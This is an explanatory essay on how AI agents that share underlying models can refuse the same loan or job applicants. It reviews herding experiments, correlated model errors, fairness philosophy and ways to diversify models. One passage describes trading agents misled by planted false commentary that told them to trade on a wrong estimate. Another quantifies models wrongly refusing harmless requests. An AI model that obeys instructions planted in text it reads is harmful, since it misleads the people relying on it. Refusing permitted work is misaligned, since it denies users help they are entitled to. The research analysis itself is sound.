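Early refusals are weaker evidence if they come from agents that share a model. Each independent unfavourable check multiplies the odds that an applicant is unsuitable by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, so three such checks raise the odds from even to 12.7 to 1. Three refusals from agents that share a model count as only one check, which raises the odds to about 2.33 to 1.

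| How the three refusals came about | Chance that the applicant is unsuitable |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks, decisions hidden from the other agents | 93% |
| Independent checks, each agent sees the earlier refusals | 75% |
| One model made all three decisions | 70% |

An agent that treats all three situations like the first will be too harsh on the applicant. Suppose a fourth agent runs on an independent model and its check is favourable. If it treats the three earlier refusals as independent, it will estimate an 84% chance that the applicant is unsuitable and refuse. If it knows that one model produced all three, it will estimate a 50% chance and might approve the applicant.

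Refusals by copies of one model can set off a cascade among agents on other models only if those agents can see the refusals, treat them as evidence, and fail to correct for their common origin. In lending, other agents often can't see refusals, because a credit file shows that someone applied but not that the lender refused. They can see them when a merchant is on Mastercard's MATCH list.

Correcting for a common origin requires knowing which model made each decision. Reed and colleagues note that companies in the AI supply chain often keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, so a lender may not know which model another lender's vendor uses. Even knowing the models would not allow an exact correction, because different models make some of the same mistakes. Refusals from three models are therefore usually worth more than one independent check but less than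 three.

### Experiments on whether agents follow one another

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found that language models followed the crowd less than people did. They repeated a classic experiment, first run with finance professionals, in which traders weigh a private signal about an investment against market trends. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), which Lee also co-wrote, the models followed their private signal 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades accounted for 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and roughly 20% of the professionals'.

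The models' behaviour depended on their instructions and on how information was presented. When Hansen and Lee told them to maximise profit, they began to follow others when it paid to do so, but they still missed most of these opportunities and made more cascade trades that did not pay. When red stood for good news and green for bad, about a quarter of all decisions were outright errors, even though the probabilities in the prompt had not changed. A red warning beside an applicant's name might therefore influence an agent more than the evidence behind it justifies.

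A much larger experiment points to the opposite conclusion. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, created 168,480 agents from 13 models and had them recommend songs. Each agent saw 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and recommended any number of them. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing anyone else's recommendations. The model's other agents were split into 16 separate markets of 720, where each agent saw how many recommendations every song already had. In half of these markets, the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

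The counts changed what every model recommended. On average, they moved recommendations away from the agents' independent choices about nine times as far as in a well-known experiment with people, and about four times as far when the list was sorted by popularity. For every model, in the markets with sorted lists, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents choosing alone did.

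People also corrected early mistakes more reliably than the models did. In 15 of the 16 markets in the human experiment, later choices moved back towards the songs that people liked when choosing independently. In the models' sorted markets, the average change was close to zero. The comparison is rough because the people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents only read lyrics.

The two experiments may have produced different results because their agents had different information. Hansen and Lee's agents had a private signal with a stated accuracy, while the song agents had to choose among 48 unfamiliar titles before reading any lyrics. An agent with a full loan application has plenty of private information but isn't told how accurate its own judgement is, so it could behave like either group.

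Agents in the song experiment could see how many recommendations a song had, but not whether another agent had rejected it. A song with a low count might have been unpopular or just unread, so having a low count was more like being overlooked than being refused. An applicant with no approvals on a shared platform could be disadvantaged in the same way, even if no lender had turned them down.

It may be possible to test whether one refusal leads to others by studying a single agent. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. The researchers measured how a single agent responds to different numbers of shares and used this to predict how far a post would spread through a whole network. A lender could similarly show its agent the same application with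 no earlier refusals, then with one, two and three, and see when the decision changes.

### Experiments on matching and differing

Agents can also make the same choice without seeing each other's decisions. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a month. Under one set of instructions, participants only had to give a valid answer. Under the other two, they were told they would earn a reward for matching another player's answer or for differing from it. Each model answered every question 50 times under each set of instructions.

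| How often two players gave the same answer | People | Copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason to match or differ | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models understood the task, and many wrote that they should choose something obscure. But copies of the same model often chose the same obscure answer. When they were supposed to differ, copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93% of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 did so only 11% of the time. Models did better when Ballestero and colleagues told them to write a long list of valid answers and pick one at random.

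Nobody in these games could refuse anything, but differing from competitors matters in hiring. In Baek and colleagues' model of the interview market, firms hire more people if they interview candidates whom their competitors overlook. If AI agents that share an underlying model look for overlooked candidates, they might all find the same ones.

The games also suggest that telling agents they share a model may not be enough. When told that the other player was an identical copy, the models discussed this in their reasoning, but on average their results hardly changed. This is only weak evidence that agents would fail to correct for three refusals coming from one model, because that is a different task.

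### Experiments with trading agents

In financial markets, agents' decisions feed back into the prices they all see. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, first gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then checked whether the remaining parts were correlated across models.

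If N agents' remaining decisions each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as the number of agents grows. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so averaging over any number of such models would remove at most about half the variance.

Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, while pairs from the same company were not significantly more correlated than other pairs. Only seven models were compared, so one or two unusual ones could have strongly affected this result. In the song experiment, more capable models followed the crowd less. The two findings are compatible because agents that reach the same conclusion independently have less need to copy each other. If both findings hold for screening, using more capable models could make refusals more likely to coincide from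 the start but less likely to spread between agents.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Each market contained agents that all ran the same model, from Anthropic or Google, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The price followed the true value more closely as agents replaced more of the random traders.

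The benefit disappeared when every agent received the same false commentary. In each round, eight comments claimed that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, pricing errors were then five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

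These agents could buy, sell or hold an asset, but could not refuse a trading partner. The false commentary worked much like a false watchlist entry, since every agent read it and acted on it. But it also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures whether models obey instructions in the text they read. A watchlist entry that only described someone wrongly might have less effect.

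### A model of shared faults and deference

Nagaraj and Lee, of the US Federal Reserve System, use mathematics to study the harm from a large group of agents. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a shared model has a fault, which would add one unit of harm per agent. Each agent also causes an average of 0.15 units for unrelated reasons, so the expected harm is 0.18 units per agent.

Nagaraj and Lee average the harm over the worst 5% of cases. With thousands of agents, the unrelated harms even out at 0.15 units. The shared fault is present in 3% of all cases, which make up three-fifths of the worst 5%, so it adds 0.6 units and brings the average to 0.75. Adding more agents on the same model never lowers the average below 0.75, but without the shared fault it would fall to 0.15.

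If agents respond to each other, so that each agent's harm includes a fraction λ of the average among its peers, all the figures grow by a factor of 1/(1 − λ). This kind of deference amplifies a shared fault but does not create one. At λ = 0.6, the figure of 0.75 becomes about 1.9.

Deference can create a shared risk if it increases under stress. Nagaraj and Lee give every agent a different model, with no shared fault, and let deference (λ) rise from 0.1 in normal times to 0.6 in the 3% of cases when conditions are bad. The average harm in the worst 5% of cases is then 0.29, compared with 0.17 overall. Different models do not remove this risk, because the agents still copy each other at the same time. Lenders' agents might behave like this if they took other lenders' refusals more seriously during a recession. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in deference a conjecture that no experiment has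 tested.

The paper also examines agents that persuade each other through messages. How far the persuasion spreads depends on how many other agents each persuaded agent goes on to persuade. The same arithmetic would apply to warnings about an applicant. If each refusal led to 0.8 further refusals on average, the spread would stop after about five refusals, including the first. If each led to 1.2, the refusals might still die out early, but otherwise they would spread to about 31% of a large group of agents. The paper's numbers are illustrations, not estimates from real systems, and its model concerns harmful actions in general, not refusals.

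### A model in which agents can decline partners

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models refusal as an explicit choice. In the model, randomly paired people play a Prisoner's Dilemma through AI agents. In the paper's numerical example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Some people are selfish, while others prefer to cooperate with anyone who will do the same.

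Each player chooses between a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained one, which can cooperate or defect. Both players see which AI the other chose. In the basic version they must then play, so selfish players can exploit anyone with a moral AI. Cooperative players earn less and become rarer, until nobody uses the moral AI.

An extension of the model lets either player decline the match, in which case both get a fixed payoff, say 2. One possible outcome is that everybody adopts the moral AI and declines anyone who has not. Even selfish people do this, because they get 3 by cooperating and only 2 if everyone declines them. But the right to decline does not guarantee this outcome, because the model has other equilibria in which selfish people still do better.

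In the cooperative outcome, every partner would refuse anyone who kept an unconstrained AI, even a person who had meant to cooperate. This is systemic exclusion without a cascade, because each player applies the same rule to a visible label and nobody learns from earlier refusals. The excluded person could get back in by switching AI, which is free in the model. In practice, a person's employer might choose the AI, or the approved one might be too expensive.

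Such labels are beginning to exist. Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent Protocol, which requires an agent to provide an "Agent Card" with details including its provider, version and capabilities. The card does not certify how the agent will behave, but an agent that had a bad experience with one model could use the card to refuse to deal with any agent that relies on that model.

### Shared ratings for agents and their users

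A reputation system that pooled agents' verdicts would help refusals spread by making them visible. Its results would depend heavily on whether it counted verdicts by agent or by model. Suppose ten agents have assessed an applicant, using checks that are each 70% accurate. Six agents share a model that refused, and the other four are split between two independent models that both approved. Counting by agent gives six refusals and four approvals, which suggests an 84% chance that the applicant is unsuitable. Counting by model gives one refusal and two approvals, which lowers that chance to 30%.

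A rating system could avoid this error by recording which model produced each verdict. It would also need to record whether an agent had seen the existing rating before deciding, since an agent that merely followed the rating adds no new evidence. If the system published only an average score, later agents could not correct for shared models or copied verdicts.

Ratings could also attach to an agent instead of the person it represents. A seller might give an agent a low rating for cancelling an order, and other sellers might then decline to deal with it. If the rating followed the underlying model, one agent's behaviour could affect thousands of unrelated customers. If it followed only the individual agent, a dishonest user could escape it by starting a new one. Mastercard's list is meant to solve the same problem by naming the people behind a business.

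### When a supplier withdraws a model

Agents that share a model can also stop serving people at the same time because they lose access to it. A US government order against Anthropic showed that this was possible. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026, and they returned on 1 July.

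How those 19 days affected an applicant depended on the firm's fallback, which could be human staff, an older Claude model or another company's model. The Cambridge survey's figures imply that at least three in ten of the financial firms using Anthropic's models also used OpenAI's. But those firms did not necessarily have a lending agent ready to run on OpenAI's models.

Switching models can keep a service running and still increase systemic exclusion. In the earlier example of ten lenders on three independent models, all ten refuse the same 2.7% of people. If one model disappears and the lenders using it switch to one of the other two, the share refused by all ten rises to 9%, even though every lender stays open and none becomes stricter.

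A forced withdrawal also lets researchers measure how much a model affects who gets refused. Firms that switched on 12 June did so because of a government order, not because their applicants had changed. Researchers with access to these firms' records could compare decisions on similar applicants before, during and after the withdrawal, using firms that did not switch as a comparison group. They could also check whether several firms refused the same person more often while they relied on the same replacement.

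## When being refused by everyone is wrong

Ten lenders can refuse the same person without any of them wronging that person. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes such an outcome unjust. Most of them write about hiring and lending algorithms, but their arguments concern who gets refused and why, so they apply with little change when an AI agent makes the decision. Dangerous requests to AI models need separate treatment because the aim may be for every model to refuse them.

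### From one arbitrary decision to many

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, made the best-known argument in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). It has five premises:

1. A decision is arbitrary if the method behind it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly.
2. Firms do not owe it to applicants to pursue their own aims well, so one firm's arbitrary rejection does not in itself wrong anyone.
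3. If many firms use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, the same arbitrary rejection will recur across a sector.
4. Exclusion from many of the opportunities in an important part of life is a serious harm that needs a justification.
5. An arbitrary method provides no justification, since it does not even benefit the firms.

They conclude that the exclusion is wrong even if no single rejection was.

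To support the second premise, Creel and Hellman imagine a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The firm will hire worse staff, but it would be odd for an applicant to complain that the firm had neglected its own profits. An applicant could complain if the firm had advertised other criteria, or if it rejected people because of their race, but the wrong would then be the broken commitment or the discrimination, not the arbitrariness. A single mistake does not make a method arbitrary, because every method makes mistakes.

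The third premise relies on a common fault in machine learning, where a model learns accidental patterns in its training data. Suppose the few graduates of Williams College in a dataset all happened to be terrible employees. A model trained on it might reject every Williams graduate. If one employer used the model, those graduates could apply elsewhere, but if the whole sector used it, every employer in the sector would reject them.

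Creel and Hellman defend the fourth premise only briefly, noting that several theories of justice would support it because widespread exclusion can leave a person with too little freedom, too few chances to develop their abilities, or a lower standing in society. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) add that the harm has a threshold. They hold that being refused one job or loan is not a harm but being refused all of them is, and they accept that being refused most of them may sometimes be enough. The systemic exclusion rate would miss that last harm, since it doesn't count a person whom 99 of 100 lenders refuse.

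The argument makes it hard to say who is responsible. An employer that buys a flawed algorithm wrongs nobody at first, but seems to become part of a wrong once its competitors buy the same product. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single organisation to blame, and that one organisation cannot always fix the problem alone.

### An objection to the whole system

In a later version of the argument, Creel avoids this difficulty by objecting to the system instead of to any one firm. This version uses contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an arrangement is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles behind it. As *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* summarises it, the people monoculture excludes could reasonably reject monoculture if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce exclusion instead of just moving it to other people. Creel's preferred alternative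 is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

Creel argues that applicants have had a chance if a human considered them, whether or not they got the job. By that standard, an alternative to shared screening can give more people a chance, rather than only changing who is excluded, even though the number of jobs is roughly fixed. Suppose ten employers each hire a different person from the same 100 applicants, and each has time to read 50 applications. Ninety people end up without a job however the employers screen. If they share a screening algorithm, all ten read the same 50, and nobody reads the rest. If they screen independently, the probability that nobody reads a given application is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

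Hedden and Raghavan reply that being considered for a job is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get it. They compare this to sport, where a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. They accept that an interview can give practice or encouragement, but many applicants never find out that a human read their application. This reply is convincing for applicants who would have been rejected anyway, but less so for someone the algorithm misjudged, because a human reader might have noticed the mistake and changed who got the job.

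The abstract of Creel's talk in MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025) describes a small number of people whom one system might repeatedly reject because of its quirks. Those people may have nothing else in common, so Creel's argument does not depend on bias against a social group.

### Narrow paths to opportunity

In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) locate the problem in the structure of opportunities. They adopt Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, the narrow places people must pass through to reach what they value. Fishkin discusses an imaginary society that gives all its rewards to warriors and chooses its warriors by a test at age sixteen. Even if every child had the same training and the test were accurate, people with other talents would have no way to live well.

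A bottleneck's severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and on how strictly it controls them. Its legitimacy depends on whether it is well justified. Jain and colleagues argue that severity should take priority, so a well-justified test that controls nearly everything deserves more scrutiny than an unjustified one that controls very little. The Swedish default records became a more severe bottleneck when employers as well as banks began to rely on them, even if the records were accurate.

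On this view, using varied algorithms is valuable only if it gives more people access to opportunities. Jain and colleagues imagine a society with a single algorithm that gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. They consider this society's opportunities plural, although it has only one decision-maker and one criterion. By the same reasoning, ten lenders with ten different models would not provide plural opportunities if they all refused the same people. The theory helps to decide which bottlenecks to widen first, but its measures are qualitative, and it doesn't specify how severe a bottleneck must be to be unacceptable.

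### Lotteries and unequal merit

Perhaps fairness requires that everyone have some chance. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asked when fairness requires choosing at random who gets something when there is not enough for everyone. In Broome's theory, fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, where a person's claim is a duty owed to that person. In an example from Wintein and Heilmann (2024), *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40. A fair division gives Abram 10 and Benvolio 30.

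Nobody can divide a job this way, so Broome would divide the chances of getting it. People with equal claims should have equal chances, and people with stronger claims should have better ones. Monoculture seems to violate this, because a shared ranking gives each applicant a chance of either 0 or 1. Polyculture seems to give most people a chance in between.

Hedden and Raghavan have two answers. The first is that applicants differ in merit, so their claims are unequal, and fairness may require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. Broome thinks it implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should have no chance, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that he offers no further argument.

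Their second answer is that even if Broome is right, monoculture could come closer to his ideal. Suppose two applicants should have chances of 90% and 10%. A shared algorithm that always picks the stronger one gives them 100% and 0%, which is 10 percentage points off for each. A system that gives each 50% is 40 points off.

The second answer works only when merit differs a lot. If the ideal chances are 55% and 45%, always choosing the stronger applicant is off by 45 points, while a coin toss is off by only 5. Creel and Hellman suggest that algorithms often have to choose between people of about equal merit. In their example, one model recommends every well-qualified applicant except Juan, and an equally accurate model recommends all of them except Alice. If every employer happens to use the first model, Juan gets no recommendations, and his merit does not explain why.

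Broome's theory also cannot fully explain what is bad about being refused everywhere, because it concerns only how people fare relative to each other. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that fairness "has been perfectly achieved" if people with equal claims all get nothing. Ten lenders that refused every applicant would pass this test. Wintein and Heilmann therefore add an absolute kind of fairness, which requires satisfying some claims in full whatever others receive. A person who is owed money has such a claim, but an ordinary loan applicant probably does not.

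Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that polyculture would share opportunities more evenly over time. They note that the same person could come second on every list each year. They add that combining many independent judgements tends to make a market more accurate. An accurate market will keep choosing the same strong candidates, whereas a single noisy algorithm might exclude different people each year. Polyculture could therefore reduce mistakes but leave the same people without work for longer.

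### Three people at the same closed doors

Hedden and Raghavan retell Cathy O'Neil's account of Kyle Behm, a qualified job applicant whom employers kept rejecting. Behm learned that they had all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down because of a mental health condition. If the condition was irrelevant to the work, even one such rejection could be discriminatory. The Williams graduate is a cleaner test of the theories, because rejecting graduates of one college is foolish but not normally discriminatory.

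Creel and Hellman would say that the graduate is wronged only when the rejections spread across the sector. The contractualist argument leads to the same conclusion, and it is strong here because employers would gain from a better method. Jain and colleagues would find the bottleneck severe and illegitimate. Hedden and Raghavan can reply that somebody else gets each job, so no more people are out of work. The graduate still has a complaint if jobs should go to those with the strongest claims, but on Hedden and Raghavan's view that complaint is about the error, not about how many firms share it. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when there is only one algorithm, but that is an advantage only if somebody checks.

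A lender has a good reason to refuse a borrower who cannot repay, and a loan might leave the borrower worse off as well. The contractualist objection fails in this case because an alternative that gave this person a loan would be costly. Broome's lottery does not help either, since it is hard to see what claim the borrower has to the money. Bommasani and colleagues accept that refusal by everyone can be justified.

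Creel and Hellman argue that a rational method might not justify very great exclusion, because its rationality shows only that it serves the company. The bottleneck theory suggests that reducing how much else depends on credit is a better response than making the loan. US bankruptcy records suggest that a person who is a bad credit risk can still be a good employee.

**A lawful but unpopular business.** Suppose every bank refuses to open an account for a tobacco shop to avoid bad publicity. This is not arbitrary by Creel and Hellman's definition, since avoiding bad publicity serves a bank's aims. Their argument can still apply, because they require a justification for any exclusion from something important, and a small gain for each bank may not be enough. The owner is probably harmed less than someone excluded from all work, since the owner could sell something else.

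The replies about jobs are weakest in this case, because the number of bank accounts is not fixed and serving the shop would not mean passing over a more deserving customer. The burden an alternative would place on banks is harder to judge, because a bank that served the shop alone might attract all the protests, while each might attract few if they all served it. But a bank has some freedom to choose its customers, and that freedom would mean little if it ended whenever other banks made the same choice.

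Fishkin's theory gives another reason for concern, because it calls for several sources of authority over which ways of life are open to people. If all banks apply the same values, they can in effect close a business that the legislature has chosen to permit. This is true whether the banks share an AI model or just fear the same bad publicity.

### When refusals should agree

In all three cases, the person needs only one decision-maker to say yes. The same is true of someone who asks AI agents for help making a weapon. If nine agents refuse and the tenth gives usable instructions, the nine refusals haven't stopped that person from getting help.

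Suppose each model wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests and wrongly answers 5% of dangerous ones. Each person sends their request to ten agents, which run on one or more independent models.

| Independent models behind the ten agents | Harmless requests that every agent refuses | Dangerous requests that at least one agent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
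| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |
| 10 | Almost none | 40.1% |

Both columns assume that the models make mistakes independently. With three models, a harmless request is shut out only if all three wrongly refuse it (0.05³), but a dangerous request gets through if at least one wrongly accepts it (1 − 0.95³).

Whether three models are better than one depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous. Moving from one model to three reduces the harmless requests that every agent refuses from about 50,000 to 125, but raises the dangerous requests that at least one agent answers from 5 to about 14. The change is worth making unless one dangerous answer is more than about 5,400 times as bad as one harmless request that every agent refuses.

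With five models instead of three, only about 125 more harmless requests get answered, and so do about eight more dangerous ones. Adding the two models is worthwhile only if answering a dangerous request is less than about 15 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Most of the benefit to harmless users comes from the second and third models, while the danger keeps growing with each model added.

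A wrongly approved loan or hire usually does limited damage, and the firm that made the mistake bears much of it, so independent decisions are a reasonable protection against error. When instructions could help someone kill thousands of people, it is far more valuable for every system to refuse. Refusal also does most people little harm, since few careers depend on getting such instructions. It may still be unfair to the few harmless users who need them, but Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, accepts that a greater good can override fairness. He thinks a coin toss would be the fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that one should save the five anyway.

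Sanctions checks are harder because wrongly accepting a customer and wrongly refusing one are both serious mistakes. Going by Huyut's results, banks that used different models would let more listed people through than banks that all used Gemma. But an innocent person refused by every bank loses access to banking, which almost everyone needs. Refusal by every bank is therefore easier to defend for people on the list than for people who only have a similar name.

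Agents can all refuse the same dangerous requests without making the same decisions about everything else. Ten lenders could use one narrow filter for requests about weapons and still assess loans with different models. The filter should block requests rather than people, so that a microbiologist whose question about a toxin is blocked isn't refused a loan because of it.

Agreement among most providers to refuse may still achieve little. In the test of protein-design prompts, one of the 19 models refused almost nothing. If a model like that is capable enough to help make a weapon, someone who wants one can use it however strict the other 18 are.

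## Using different models, combining them or adding chance

When one firm wrongly refuses someone a loan or job, that person should usually be able to find another firm that says yes, unlike someone making a dangerous request. Firms could make that more likely by buying models from different suppliers, training models to make different mistakes, or leaving some close decisions to chance. They could also combine several models into one, which reduces mistakes but doesn't give applicants a second opinion. The evidence comes mostly from theory, simulations and tests in which models grade answers, not from agents that decide on applicants.

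### Buying from different suppliers

Switching suppliers helps a wrongly refused applicant only if the new supplier's model doesn't make the same mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, using language models as judges to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

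Hossain and colleagues convert this into a number of independent judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their combined votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For these three, that is 3/2.12, or 1.4.

The formula measures how much averaging reduces error, but not how many people every model would refuse. The correlation itself is more useful for an applicant. Suppose two models each wrongly refuse 8% of good applicants, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. Both models then refuse 4.8% of good applicants, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. If the first model wrongly refuses someone, there is a 60% chance that the second will too.

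Using models from different companies made almost no difference by itself. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Adjusting for how hard each question was for weaker models barely changed the result, although different questions may be hard for strong models.

Leading models' errors were much less correlated with those of small downloadable models, averaging 0.07. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time. At those rates, a small model would still repeat about 45% of a leading model's errors and add many of its own. A lender that chose a small model for variety would wrongly refuse far more people.

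Other tests also suggest that a model's brand is a poor guide to its errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model from Google and a large Qwen model from Alibaba had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations exaggerate the models' shared faults, because even two perfect forecasters would give the same probability for every event and so make identical errors whenever the outcome was a surprise.

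Changing the model may still vary agents' answers more than rewording its instructions. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, gave six small models 11 different prompts for a word game. When a program grouped the results by similarity, the groups matched the six models exactly, regardless of the prompt. Neither change, though, would correct an error in a credit file or watchlist that agents share.

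### Training models to err differently

A vendor that trains its own models can also look for variety among models that are about equally accurate. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examined eight datasets and considered all the simple models within 1% of the best accuracy. These models gave conflicting predictions for 4% to 53% of people, depending on the dataset. In one dataset on violent reoffending, they conflicted for 73% of African-Americans and 37% of white people.

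Those people's outcomes depend on which of several good models a firm uses. A vendor could therefore give its clients different models with little loss of accuracy. But the percentages include anyone about whom at least one near-best model disagrees, and two models chosen at random might disagree about far fewer people.

*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that in a healthcare example, choosing among equally good models still left many of the same people without help. There are about 3.3 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 qualified ones, but the sampled models produced only a narrow range of them. One reason is that institutions usually take the people with the best scores. Another is that the data can lead every accurate model to rate some qualified people as risky.

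In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask how to train several accurate models from one dataset so that they are rarely all wrong about the same person. The simplest method is to divide the data. If a model trained on one part is wrong about a person with probability q, t models trained on separate parts are all wrong about that person with probability qᵗ. If q is 10%, three models are all wrong with probability 0.1%. Each part must be large enough to train an accurate model, so three models need three times as much data as one.

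Their other method trains every model on all the data but changes the seed, which sets the random choices made during training. This helps if a person's result depends mainly on the seed, but not if the dataset misleads nearly every model trained on it.

Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for training methods that are stable in a particular sense. If the seed stays the same and the dataset is replaced by another from the same population, the prediction about any given person must stay the same with probability at least 1 − ρ. For at least a share 1 − √ρ of datasets, the probability that k models with different seeds are all wrong about someone is then at most

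(2q + √ρ)ᵏ,

provided q is below one half. With q at 10%, ρ at 0.01% and three models, the limit is 0.21³, or 0.9%, for at least 99% of datasets.

Stability produces variety because, if changing the data rarely changes the prediction, most errors must come from the seed, and a new seed gives the person a new chance. However, the amount of data needed grows roughly with 1/ρ² or faster, so Cohen and colleagues consider dividing the data more practical unless a firm needs the stability for another reason.

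Neither method can supply information that is missing from the data. Suppose one in 1,000 people belongs to a group with an unusual but good work history. A random sample of 1,000 records will include nobody from that group 37% of the time, and every model trained on that sample may then reject the whole group. With 5,000 records, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%.

A shared foundation model can also undo much of the benefit of using different systems. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a foundation model has a flaw affecting a particular applicant. Each system built on it has an 82% chance of wrongly refusing that applicant if the flaw is present and a 2% chance if it isn't, so its overall error rate for the applicant is 10%. Three systems built on separate foundation models would all wrongly refuse the applicant 0.1% of the time, but three built on the same one would do so 5.5%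 of the time, even if their developers adapted it independently.

Cohen and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical, but Hossain and colleagues ran a small test as part of their experiment, giving two copies of a Qwen model the same additional training with different seeds. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second copy to a panel of judges was worth only about a tenth of an independent judge. Firms that adapt the same foundation model probably cannot get much variety by changing the seed.

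### Combining models into one

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single system could be as accurate as a polyculture if it combined all the polyculture's models into an ensemble. They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates, in which each estimate of a candidate's value was the true value plus random noise. Firms made the best hires when they all used the average of the estimates, did almost as well when each used its own, and did somewhat worse when they all used the same individual estimate.

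Averaging does best because every decision then uses all the available information, while a firm with its own estimate uses only a small part of it. Averaging ten independent estimates reduces the typical error by more than two-thirds.

An ensemble can also help firms learn. If firms always hire whoever looks best, they may never discover that someone they underrated would have done well. Over 200 rounds of simulated hiring, firms with separate initial information made better choices than firms that shared one firm's information, and firms that pooled all their information did better still.

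If every firm uses the same ensemble, each person gets the same decision from all of them, however accurate the ensemble is. Suppose three models each misjudge 10% of good borrowers and 10% of bad ones, their errors are independent, and each borrower applies to three lenders.

| How the lenders use the models | Good borrowers whom all three refuse | Bad borrowers whom at least one accepts |
|---|---|---|
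| All use the same model | 10% | 10% |
| Each uses a different model | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| All follow the majority of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Following the majority is better for everyone than sharing one model, but it leaves 28 times as many good borrowers without a loan as using separate models does. Lenders may still prefer following the majority to using separate models, because it rejects nearly all the bad borrowers who could otherwise find one lenient lender.

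Real models would gain less from being combined, because their errors are not independent. In the judging test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average. The majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent. On a second dataset, the majority was right 68% of the time, below the individual models' average of 71%.

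Building a combined system could also be expensive. If one employer uses a personality test and another looks at social media, a combined system would need both for every applicant. Hedden and Raghavan point out that combining the opinions of hiring managers at many firms might defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. Competing firms would have to share information that gives them an advantage over each other.

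A firm can instead use several models to find the cases where they disagree. It might send those cases to a human, or decide some of them by chance.

### Adding chance near the cutoff

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose lotteries for people close to the cutoff. If 200 people apply for 50 places, one version gives places to the top 25. The next 50 enter a draw for the other 25 places, with better odds for higher scores, and the remaining 125 get nothing. They argue that fairness requires giving people a chance, and that scores are too uncertain to separate people near the cutoff reliably.

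Suppose ten lenders use the same score and cutoff, and an applicant falls just below it. All ten will refuse. If each lender instead independently accepts such applicants with a 20% probability, the chance that all ten refuse falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An applicant who can reach only three lenders benefits less, with a 51% chance that all three refuse.

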